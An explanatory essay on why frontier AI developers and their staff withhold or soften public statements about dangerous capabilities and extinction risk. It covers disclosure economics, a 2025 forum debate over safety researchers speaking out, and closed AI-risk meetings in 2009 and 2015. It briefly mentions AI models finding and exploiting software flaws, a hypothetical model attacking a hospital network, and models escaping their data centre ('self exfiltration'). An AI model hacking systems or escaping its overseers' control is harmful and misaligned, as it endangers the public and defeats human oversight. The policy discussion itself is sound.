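# What AI developers say and withhold in public about dangerous capabilities

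## Why AI developers hold back from public statements about danger

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build weapons, breaking into computers or acting beyond human control. They publish some of what they find and withhold the rest, along with much of what their staff think about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, while policymakers sometimes have to make decisions without that information.

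Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, and people in the field call a personal estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe a "p(doom)". A company can't test for extinction risk the way it can test for a dangerous capability, because estimating the risk means judging where growing capabilities and alignment failures might lead. Two people who have seen the same test results can reasonably put it at 1% and at 30%.

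By many accounts, people in AI companies talk about danger more freely in private than in print. Working through a single case helps distinguish the reasons, which are easy to confuse.

### One finding and four reasons to keep quiet

Suppose a developer gives its new model the source code of ten programs, each of which runs on millions of computers. In three of them, the model finds a serious flaw that nobody had noticed and writes working code to exploit it. The testers used a particular set of tools and instructions, and the model had been trained with a new method. Over lunch, two of the testers tell their manager that they doubt the company can control the next model.

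A company that finds a dangerous capability in its model could disclose that the capability exists, how strong it is, how testers brought it out, and what its staff fear. If the company says "We can't talk about this," it might be referring to any of these.

One reason AI developers hold back is the risk of misuse. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the risk comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, and sometimes just showing that something is possible helps others repeat it. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which pointing out a potent option helps attackers who would otherwise have to search through a huge number of them,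 even if every fact is already in print.

The flaw and the exploit code are data hazards, and the developer has good reason to withhold them until the software's makers have fixed the flaw. The testers' tools and instructions probably deserve longer protection, since they would work on the next program too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities as potentially sensitive to share. The risk of misuse is now a weak reason to withhold the mere fact that the ability exists. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote in a signed comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier developers, that AI agents can discover and exploit real software flaws. An attacker would also learn almost nothing from hearing that two testers are worried.

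Developers also have commercial reasons to stay silent. The training method is worth money to competitors, and the level of a dangerous capability shows them how far behind they are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that insights into algorithms increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, and that governments and developers may need to restrict some of them anyway to prevent misuse. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a developer is withholding information for commercial reasons, to prevent misuse, or both. How much protection trade secrets need is also in dispute. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws a parallel with computer security, where industry also objected that openness would threaten trade secrets. Openness grew regardless, and the industry does not seem to have suffered badly. A trade secret also loses its value once rivals have caught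 up, and protecting it is no reason to hide the result from a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

A developer's legal exposure depends largely on what it knew and when. If someone later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers will want the document in which the developer measured that ability. They will want the message in which an employee doubted the company's control even more. Legal risk therefore gives developers the strongest reason to withhold the facts that would help an attacker least. The law can also require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Employees also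 worry about the legal agreements they have signed. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME in 2024 that he might lose access to equity worth millions of dollars for giving an interview.

The remaining reason is embarrassment: people withhold or soften a statement because of how it would make them or their employer look. This can apply to nearly everything in the example except the technical method. The ability sounds reckless, a high success rate with weak safeguards sounds worse, and staff fears would attract press coverage. In April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, as Angelo reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better…’* (2026). Some of those leaders were facing personal attacks at the time, so vanity is too simple an explanation. Companies also treat reputation as a financial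 matter, and often mention it alongside legal liability. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate AI disclosures, quotes a January 2024 annual report in which a company told investors that AI could bring "reputational harm and increased liability exposure".

Reputation seems a fair reason for choosing words carefully, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding the ability from the people whose computers are at risk. Concern for reputation can also harm everyone else. Bostrom describes how able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks in order to protect their reputations, which leaves important work undone. Extinction risk is an obvious example of a subject they might avoid.

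When an executive withholds something as an "information hazard", the term doesn't show whether the motive is to protect the public or the company. Either use can be correct. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes embarrassment and the loss of intellectual property, because true information can harm its owner as well as the public.

Comparing what a developer will tell different audiences can help show why it holds back in public. Worries about misuse and rivals should mostly fade if the listener is a trusted tester under a confidentiality agreement. Embarrassment shrinks but doesn't vanish, since the tester may be appalled. Legal exposure can grow if the listener is a regulator. A company that will brief nobody is probably protecting itself, though it may also fear leaks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI institutes,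 points out that each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak.

### Audiences, and why writing is different

Charnock and colleagues consider models that developers use internally for sensitive work such as AI research, and assess the risks of disclosing each type of fact about them. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker get around it. Revealing that a company is shifting computing power to internal use could make its rivals speed up. Admitting that models work for long stretches without human review invites scrutiny. To address most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a short summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and to independent evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models. In the imagined case, the public would learn that the model is much better at hacking than earlier models, evaluators would see the scores and the method,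 and the makers of the software would be told about its flaws.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the filters. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to the models can't easily check a report, and that a duty to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it would then have to disclose what it found.

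In June 2024, current and former AI company employees wrote an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argued that the companies had only weak obligations to share information on capabilities and risks with governments "and none with civil society" (quoted in Computer Weekly). SB 53 and similar laws have since given governments a stronger claim to this information, but the public still depends mostly on what developers choose to publish.

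The form of a statement matters as much as its audience. Many people may review a research paper or a system card, which is a report published with a model that describes its tests, abilities, faults and safeguards, before it is released. A social media post is only a few lines long, and one person decides whether to publish it. In an interview, the speaker chooses the words, but an editor decides which of them to print. A conversation with a colleague usually leaves no record.

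A public statement about danger can be quoted out of context, without the conditions that fixed its meaning. Suppose a tester writes, "With every safeguard off and a week of free access, the model could take down a hospital's network." The last eight words would make a good headline, and they would be the tester's own. In conversation, a listener could ask about the safeguards and the tester could explain. Written words can be copied without that explanation, and deleting the original may not stop them from spreading. In 2025, an Anthropic researcher took down his post about the model Claude Opus 4, but it continued to circulate.

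Employees' internal messages can become public. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on a set of OpenAI's Slack messages. Charnock and colleagues value published reports partly because regulators can return to them if a company's safety claims later prove misleading. The prospect of such scrutiny also gives a cautious employee a reason to write less.

Some evidence from central banking suggests that a public record changes what people say. Bostrom cites a 2008 study by Meade and Stasavage of the committee that sets American interest rates. After the Federal Reserve adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts, members appeared less willing to voice dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Central bankers' words can move markets, so the effect may well be weaker among AI researchers, but the mechanism looks the same.

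### How far private and public talk differ

Axios' July 2026 article *AI titans' biggest private fear* makes the most direct claim of a gap between what AI leaders say in private and in public. Its reporters write that they privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. The reporters don't name these leaders or give a count.

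The reporters say that the leaders also express their fear publicly, "in more careful ways". A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta, had signed an open letter about the risk of AI-derived bioweapons. If the reporters are right, what the leaders say about this subject in private differs from what they say in public only in its wording.

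Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that pretty much all the leading AI chief executives admit there is an enormous risk to humanity and say privately "I wish I could stop", but that only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said so in public. Russell makes the claim under his own name, which gives it some weight, but he wants governments to act, and the remarks he passes on help his case. In a later Noema interview, *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he said that both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had stated that year that they wanted to stop, provided everyone else did.

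Reports about staff views are more pessimistic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a report for the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. That number of sources is much better evidence than a single source, but "many" does not give a proportion, and some of the sources on the internal debates were outside the companies. In their on-the-record replies, neither company flatly denied the claim. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work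 is still ahead".

All of this is weak evidence for a general gap between private and public statements, even if every source is honest. Showing one would require comparing what the same person said in private and in public on the same question at about the same time, which anonymity prevents. Readers also can't see what the reporter asked or whom the reporter left out. People can use private remarks to make a good impression, too. A chief executive who says he wishes he could stop looks thoughtful without giving anything up. However, if speaking openly would harm the sources, we would expect them to be unnamed, so their anonymity shouldn't count heavily against them.

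Of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter, six withheld their names, according to The Hill, and the signers wrote that some of them feared retaliation. *Pacing the Frontier*'s signers asked the US government to support an international effort to make slowing AI development possible. A copy of the list from 28 July 2026, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), shows 1,134 signers, of whom 267, or about 24%, were anonymous. The anonymous share was probably lower largely because the earlier letter criticised employers, whereas Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the later statement. Even so, 267 people would not put their names to a view that their own bosses had endorsed in public. The lists don't show why, and they leave out anyone too cautious to sign at all.

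Many AI developers do speak openly about danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) credits Anthropic's leaders with raising extreme risks regularly and without prompting. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly confirmed that people there earnestly fear extinction, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers outside the companies have similar fears. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey is much stronger evidence of what the field believes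 than any number of unnamed quotations, though it can't show what company staff are holding back.

Developers also have an incentive to talk about danger. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observes that calling AI dangerous helps with fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, but that the same message frightens consumers. Several chief executives told its reporters in confidence that they were nervous about a public movement to ban AI.

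The gap between what developers think privately and what they say publicly is probably small, at some companies, for the broad claim that AI could be catastrophic. It is likely to be wider for specifics, such as how an unreleased model behaved last week or whether staff trust their managers to hold it back. AIWI, an organisation that studies how AI staff raise concerns, plans to survey employees at six frontier developers anonymously, while verifying that they work there. The survey would at least help estimate how many people have a concern and keep it to themselves.

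## The arguments for reticence and for open debate

Almost nobody wants AI developers to publish everything or nothing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom notes that even the most open company could be more open, for instance by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen to management meetings. He treats openness about source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices whose effects may differ. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), Whittlestone and Ovadya add the questions of when to release something and to whom.

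The dispute over reticence is mostly about capabilities, and about something missing from Bostrom's list: what the staff are afraid of.

### The case for reticence

Defenders of reticence can argue that journalists and opponents tend to distort frightening statements about AI, which harms the speaker and makes the public discussion worse. They can also argue that people talk more frankly in private, where they can persuade the colleagues who make the decisions, and that announcing a powerful ability encourages rivals to build it. On this view, a worried employee should raise the matter inside the company and be careful outside it.

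The claim about distortion is hard to deny, since a headline rarely has room for a warning's conditions. One objection is that a careful speaker can phrase a warning so that no single sentence sounds alarming. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, has described people doing this by saying "self exfiltration" instead of saying that a model might escape the data centre. This probably works, but most of the public won't understand the warning. A better objection is that silence doesn't prevent distortion either, because other people will then describe the developer's views for it. Defenders of reticence can reply that a company can't deny a quotation the way it can deny a rumour.

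Distortion harms the speaker, but public statements can also harm the discussion, even when everyone quotes them accurately. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he refuses to publicly give his p(doom) or his forecast of when AI will match human abilities. He said people anchor on a prominent person's number without asking whether skill at interpreting models makes someone a good forecaster. He also thinks the number matters little for planning, because early and late dates are both plausible enough that safety researchers should prepare for both.

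If modest experts decline to give numerical estimates while confident ones keep giving them, the public hears mostly from the confident ones. Anonymous surveys largely solve this problem because they give no single person's guess special weight.

Nanda's experience also supports the claim that private talk can persuade. He told 80,000 Hours that many useful safety measures would meet no opposition inside a company but will take a very long time, or never happen, unless a safety team pushes them, because staff are busy and nobody has the job of looking over the whole company for missed opportunities. He used to think that if a measure made money, somebody would already be working on it, and if it didn't, probably nobody would allow it. He now considers this badly wrong. A researcher whom colleagues trust can get such measures adopted, and might lose some of that trust by embarrassing the company.

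Outsiders can't easily check whether this strategy works. An employee who keeps quiet to preserve influence can always say that the influence will be useful later, and may sincerely believe it. Outsiders see the same silence whether the employee is winning arguments every week or gave up a year ago. Nanda would probably reply that employees can see which parts of the company they can influence. That is a good reason for employees to trust the strategy, but a much weaker one for outsiders.

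The argument about rivals comes mainly from Bostrom. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the front. In his example, making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but if one with a two-month lead pauses to do it, a less careful competitor may take its place. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

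However, Bostrom makes this argument mainly about source code and scientific ideas, and says only that openness about capabilities could "possibly" have the same effect. A developer can announce that a model can do something without explaining how. And where developers are already competing closely, none has much of a lead to protect. A defender of reticence can answer that rivals and their investors learn where to spend once they know something is possible. This seems right for a surprising result, but much less so for an ability that everybody expects within months. The argument hardly applies to employees who say they are afraid, because rivals can't copy anything from that.

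### The case for open debate

The arguments for openness are that outsiders catch errors that insiders miss, that developers owe the people they put at risk a say, and that governments act only on what the public knows.

The first argument is the ordinary one for open science. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe a strong norm of openness in AI research, where many leading conferences have moved towards open review and expect authors to release code and data. The argument applies to plans as well as results, because outsiders can't find mistakes in a plan they haven't seen. OpenAI, for example, published an approach to alignment research that would use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction risk, disagreed with the approach. But they strongly supported the decision to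 publish it, as their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote on their behalf, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too.

One argument for reticence is that useful criticism of a frontier model usually takes access and expertise, which most of the public lacks. A few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement might find more errors than a million readers, at less risk. But a company normally picks these reviewers and decides what to show them. If it has overlooked a whole type of danger, it may well not choose anyone who would think of it. Bostrom favours a middle course. He considers openness about safety techniques and goals plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations, and he thinks it desirable for outsiders to help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

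The argument that people at risk should have a say is based on fairness, so it doesn't depend on whether they find mistakes. A town's residents have a claim to know what a nearby chemical plant stores, even if none of them could run it better. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI (2018) contains a similar principle, that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". As Whittlestone and Ovadya point out, it also contains a principle of prudence, which favours restricting access when misuse is very likely and endangers public health or safety. The declaration doesn't settle which principle should take priority.

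The main objection, from the principle of prudence, is that public disclosure also informs attackers, whose victims could include the residents. But the residents are asking what kind of hazard they live beside and how large it is, which a developer can explain without giving instructions for creating it. Such an answer would usually not help an attacker much, although this is harder to avoid when the existence of an ability would itself be news to attackers.

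Some people want AI itself to be widely shared, as well as information about it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create advanced AI and determine its values. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who argued when he helped found OpenAI that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits, but he worries that many independent developers would find it harder to coordinate. If a technology makes attack much easier than defence, the more people have it, the sooner somebody is likely to use it. This is a serious argument against giving everyone the technology, but a weak one against telling people what it can do.

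Participants in the discussions behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) disagreed about how far a duty of openness should go. Some considered openness mandatory, while others considered it a matter of degree, with limits and conditions. They also disagreed about whether openness is enough by itself. Anyone can open a published two-hundred-page technical report, but only people who can understand it gain a say.

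Officials can receive confidential briefings and, under laws such as SB 53, incident reports, so the claim about governments is false if taken literally. Defenders of openness can still make the weaker argument that governments act more readily on what is public. A politician who wants to restrict a rich and popular industry needs voters and colleagues to believe in the danger, and can't read a confidential briefing aloud in a debate. Soares has said that several elected officials noticed that the companies speak of risk but don't ask anyone to stop them.

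What the public learns matters, though. In an online exchange with Soares and others in 2025, one participant argued that opinion in Washington had shifted because ChatGPT let people see for themselves what AI could do, so the shift was poor evidence that a few brave people can change opinion by speaking their minds. If that is right, the weaker claim gives developers more reason to publish what their models can do than how worried their staff are.

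### Beliefs behind the disagreement

People who agree on all these considerations can still weigh them differently. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that these differences often stem from a few beliefs that people could discuss separately: how large the risks of openness and of secrecy are, whether withholding something would prevent misuse, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive.

There can be a good case for withholding a technology even if sceptics are right that another group will build and release it anyway if enough people want it. A delay of a few months can be long enough to prepare defences. Computer security researchers have for years told the makers of a program about a flaw and waited for a repair before telling the public. The case for delay is much weaker if nobody uses the time, or if nobody knows how to fix the problem.

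*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether certain AI research should go through a risk assessment before publication, or whether this would be premature while few critical systems used AI. Whittlestone and Ovadya still treated the question as open a year later. AI agents now find and exploit real software flaws, so it would be hard to call such assessments premature.

These beliefs have little to do with embarrassment. Two people could agree about the risks, the value of delay and when the next dangerous model will arrive, and still disagree about whether an employee should tell a journalist that she is frightened, because that depends on who would bear the consequences of her speaking.

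### Who pays for speaking, and who benefits

Suppose a tester doubts her company's claim that a model is safe to use in hospitals. If she says so in public and a newspaper leaves out her caveats, she may lose her managers' goodwill, say a loss of 20. If outsiders look into her doubt and find a real fault, a thousand people, including her, each gain 1. She keeps quiet because speaking up would leave her 19 worse off, even though society as a whole would be 980 better off.

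She isn't being unusually selfish. Economists would expect people to do too little of anything that burdens them alone but benefits everybody. Her employer is in a similar position, because the bad headline would hurt the company, while the scrutiny would help its rivals' customers as much as its own. So a company's preference for silence is weak evidence about whether silence is good for the public.

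People who warn about dangerous capabilities can also benefit personally, by gaining attention, a book contract or investors, and some critics say that companies' warnings are simply marketing. But these benefits probably go mostly to people who make broad, dramatic claims, since it is hard to attract attention by reporting that a particular test was too easy. We might therefore expect too many general warnings and too few specific, checkable facts.

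Whittlestone and Ovadya want established procedures for deciding what to publish, partly so that laboratories can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Setting such rules in advance might also protect those who disclose dangerous capabilities. If every developer has to publish the result of the same test, no one has chosen to raise the alarm, and reporters can compare a worrying result with the others.

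### What a developer's silence tells its customers

Even without rules requiring disclosure, silence can hurt a company, because customers may wonder what it is hiding. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a result now known as unravelling, in which customers read silence as bad news, so all but the worst-placed firms choose to disclose.

Imagine three developers whose models would be worth 90, 60 and 30 to customers who knew everything about them, including how safe they were. Each developer knows its own figure. It can prove the figure with test results or say nothing, but it can't lie. Customers can't tell silent developers apart and consider each type equally likely, so they pay a silent developer the average of what it might be worth. If disclosure is free, the reasoning goes like this:

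1. If all three are silent, customers pay each of them (90 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 60.
2. The developer worth 90 can get 90 by proving its figure, so it speaks.
3. A silent developer must now be worth 60 or 30, and customers pay (60 + 30) / 2 = 45. The developer worth 60 gains 15 by speaking, so it speaks too.
4. Only the developer worth 30 is left. Customers know what its silence means and pay 30, whether it speaks or not.

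Free disclosure has exposed all three, and nobody had to force them.

Now suppose that any developer that speaks loses 20 through misquotation. The developer worth 90 still speaks, because it ends up with 70 rather than the 60 it would get if everyone were silent. Once it has spoken, a silent developer gets 45. The developers worth 60 and 30 would end up with 40 and 10 by speaking, so both stay quiet.

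If speaking costs 50, the developer worth 90 would keep only 40, so it does better to stay silent and take 60. The others would be left with 10 and −20 if they spoke, so they stay silent too, and customers pay each developer 60.

| Cost of speaking | Who speaks | Developer worth 90 receives | Developer worth 60 receives | Developer worth 30 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 and 60; customers infer the 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
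| 20 | Only the 90 | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| 50 | Nobody | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The last column shows that the worst developer's income doubles as the cost of being misquoted rises, even though nobody ever misquotes that developer. A journalist who misquotes a candid company therefore helps the company with the most to hide.

The result for a cost of 20 also depends on what customers expect. I reached it by starting with every developer silent. If customers instead already assume that any silent developer is worth 30, the developer worth 60 would rather speak and keep 40 than stay silent and get 30, and the customers' assumption would be correct for whoever stayed silent. Both outcomes are stable. So where misquotation is only moderately costly, a widespread expectation of disclosure might be enough to sustain disclosure, though it wouldn't be at a cost of 50.

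In 1985 Ronald Dye added that a firm may be silent because it has nothing to report. Suppose there are six developers, two worth 90, two worth 60 and two worth 30. In each pair, one has tested its model, and the other hasn't and so doesn't know its own worth. Disclosure is again free, but nobody can prove that it ran no test. The tested developers worth 90 and 60 both speak. The three untested developers and the tested one worth 30 stay silent, and customers, who can't tell these four apart, pay each of them (90 + 60 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 52.5. The tested developer would get only 30 by speaking. A rule that made developers say which tests they had run, even without the results, would let customers distinguish it from the untested ones.

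The model simplifies by assuming that statements are true, that customers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that misquotation harms every developer equally. It also gives each developer a single value, whereas skill at breaking into computers might make an AI model worth more to a security company but alarm everyone else. A developer might withhold a result to prevent misuse however good its AI model is, so customers can't infer much from that silence, and a developer with a worse AI model can claim the same reason.

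The biggest gap in the unravelling argument concerns opinions, because an employee can't prove that she privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% in the way that a company can prove a test score. The argument gives us some reason to expect developers to disclose measured capabilities, but very little reason to expect them to disclose their fears.

### The 2025 dispute over laboratory staff

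In September 2025, Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński tried to change what people would infer from individual researchers' silence. They posted *Safety researchers should take a public stance* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. They addressed staff who had joined frontier developers to make AI safer, who thought the race between the companies was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

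The post asked such people to say so publicly. It asked those with influence to press their companies to let staff speak without retaliation, and to say publicly if they failed. It also asked everyone else in the community to praise staff who spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined a company and didn't speak out.

The main argument was about coordination. In the stag hunt from game theory, each hunter can catch a rabbit alone, but catching a stag takes the whole group, so nobody hunts the stag unless they are confident the others will. Ishual and Bagiński thought that many staff would like all the companies to stop together, but that this couldn't happen while each kept the wish private. An employee could express that wish without quitting. They compared this with the Cold War, when the United States kept its nuclear weapons while people openly supported a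 deal to reduce both sides' arsenals. They also warned that a company gradually changes the people who join it, until someone who came to reform it is content to be slightly better than whoever would replace them.

Several employees answered in public, which is some evidence about how free they were to speak, though people who feared for their jobs presumably didn't comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated his view that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and wished that everyone could coordinate not to. An OpenAI colleague opposed a ban or pause but supported Gao for speaking his mind. Another felt good about advancing capabilities at the company and thought the odds of catastrophe in the next few decades were tiny, but would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic called the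 world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This employee regularly said such things inside Anthropic with little social penalty, but didn't expect the same to be true elsewhere.

Nanda was the most persistent critic. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and didn't share the view that alignment is so hard that all current plans are doomed. He also expected a public statement to achieve little. It might go unnoticed, and if it didn't, it could annoy colleagues and weaken his influence at Google DeepMind.

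Nanda then described how he thinks large companies generally handle permission to speak to the media. A company lets employees go on podcasts or talk to journalists on the record if it trusts them not to cause headlines about a safety researcher saying something shocking. Its communications department often demands the right to edit a podcast, and the hosts have reason to agree because they want to interview other employees later. An employee who causes trouble probably gets a warning or loses permission, and one who carries on after being told to stop might be fired. Nanda considered unauthorised media work much more serious than a provocative post that happens to spread.

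He wrote that people should assume anyone who represents a large company before a large audience isn't fully speaking their mind. He conceded that viewers of his own 80,000 Hours interview who assumed otherwise might draw some incorrect conclusions. He thought this was a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

Soares wanted researchers only to mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, and then to carry on with the interview. If a company withdrew permission for interviews over that, he thought its researchers could probably do more good elsewhere. Companies point to their alignment researchers to justify risky work, so cheerful interviews with those researchers help to reassure the public. Nanda replied that the people who approve interviews are responsible for protecting the company's image. Other people decide which safety methods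 to use, so a cautious press office is little evidence of whether the engineers will listen.

Both of them are probably partly right. Soares acknowledged that a first warning might be mere bureaucratic habit, and suggested that the researcher contest it and see what senior managers decide. That seems a good test, because the employee would give up fairly little and the decision would reveal more about the company than its general media rules do.

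Some employees may censor themselves even when no one is threatening them. One participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, although in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to fear. This person had been scared of angering people enough to get fired, even at a time when they didn't much mind whether they left. In the model's terms, people respond to the penalty they imagine, which can be much higher than the real one. Fortune reported in September 2026 that two current Anthropic employees had publicly confirmed some of a resigning colleague's claims. Such examples may reduce the imagined penalty more than any written policy.

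Nanda feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as a group as troublemakers, and he was sure that this had already happened to some extent. He wasn't especially worried about dismissal, since a company that fired someone for speaking out would risk creating a martyr. If he is right about how managers react, one person's candour can reduce their colleagues' influence, so other people bear some of the harm from speaking out as well as receiving most of the benefit.

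Nanda also said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 laboratory employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask for everyone to be stopped, themselves included. But Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one company would change what their colleagues felt able to say. Ten months later, more than 1,200 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Fortune (2026). Its request is far milder than the one Nanda had in mind, so the number of signatures doesn't refute him. But it suggests that the wording, and whether employees' bosses have also signed, make an enormous difference to how many people will sign.

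Mild wording has its own drawback, since readers can disagree about what it commits the author to. Nanda complained that even someone who believed companies should do nothing but race could agree with the literal meaning of Gao's sentence. Another participant read the same sentence as a clear call to stop racing now. They disagreed even though both had the full text and the surrounding discussion in front of them.

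The request that outsiders distrust silent staff drew different complaints. One participant predicted that such a norm would push people into statements more extreme than their beliefs, and another called it a threat. Buteau answered that he wasn't threatening anyone and that he doesn't owe anyone his respect. But the prediction seems right, whatever he intended. In the unravelling model, customers can safely punish a silent company because the company can't lie about its figure. A researcher, however, can easily say that she favours a ban when she doesn't, and if her friends will think less of her for staying silent, she will say some things just to keep their good opinion.

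## DeepMind's private ethics board and its rule on extinction talk

DeepMind, an AI company founded in London in 2010, would not name the members of the ethics board that Google promised when it bought the company in 2014. According to a former member of its communications staff, DeepMind also once barred public discussion of extinction risk. Both practices were in keeping with the field at the time. Senior AI researchers held their two best-known early discussions of long-term danger without reporters present.

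### The closed meetings of 2009 and 2015

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. The membership was public, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. Journalists attended the 1975 meeting on condition that they published nothing until it ended, but the AI researchers met in private.

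The panellists in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) had little alarming to hide. Overall, they were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One group recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Another group was more concerned that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI to build malware that learns about its victims.

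Horvitz and Selman explained why they chose Asilomar, but not why they kept reporters out. Horvitz did explain the study itself, telling The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement because so many people were worried about intelligent machines. So part of the panel's purpose was to answer public fears about the field, though it discussed them in private.

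The newspaper's article came out in July 2009, a month before the panel's own interim report. Its headline sounded alarming, and Gizmodo called it ominous, but according to the article, the researchers generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. The headline might well have been the same with a reporter in the room. Still, meeting in private didn't prevent it, and for several weeks readers had no report from the panel to compare it with. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food.

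Some evidence suggests that the private discussion changed minds. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said he had arrived very optimistic and left wanting to be "more outspoken", particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies collect. On extinction, though, the panel's mood seems to have changed for other reasons. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, that warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

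The second meeting took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, then a new organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists, and didn't announce the conference until it was over. Elon Musk and all three DeepMind founders attended. This time the organisers gave a reason for the secrecy, writing in *AI conference* (2015) that they admitted no media "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions".

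The organisers also applied what they called Chatham House Rules. The usual rules let people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. The Puerto Rico version was stricter and barred people from sharing anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Most speakers later gave permission and posted their talks, and the organisers published a list of participants.

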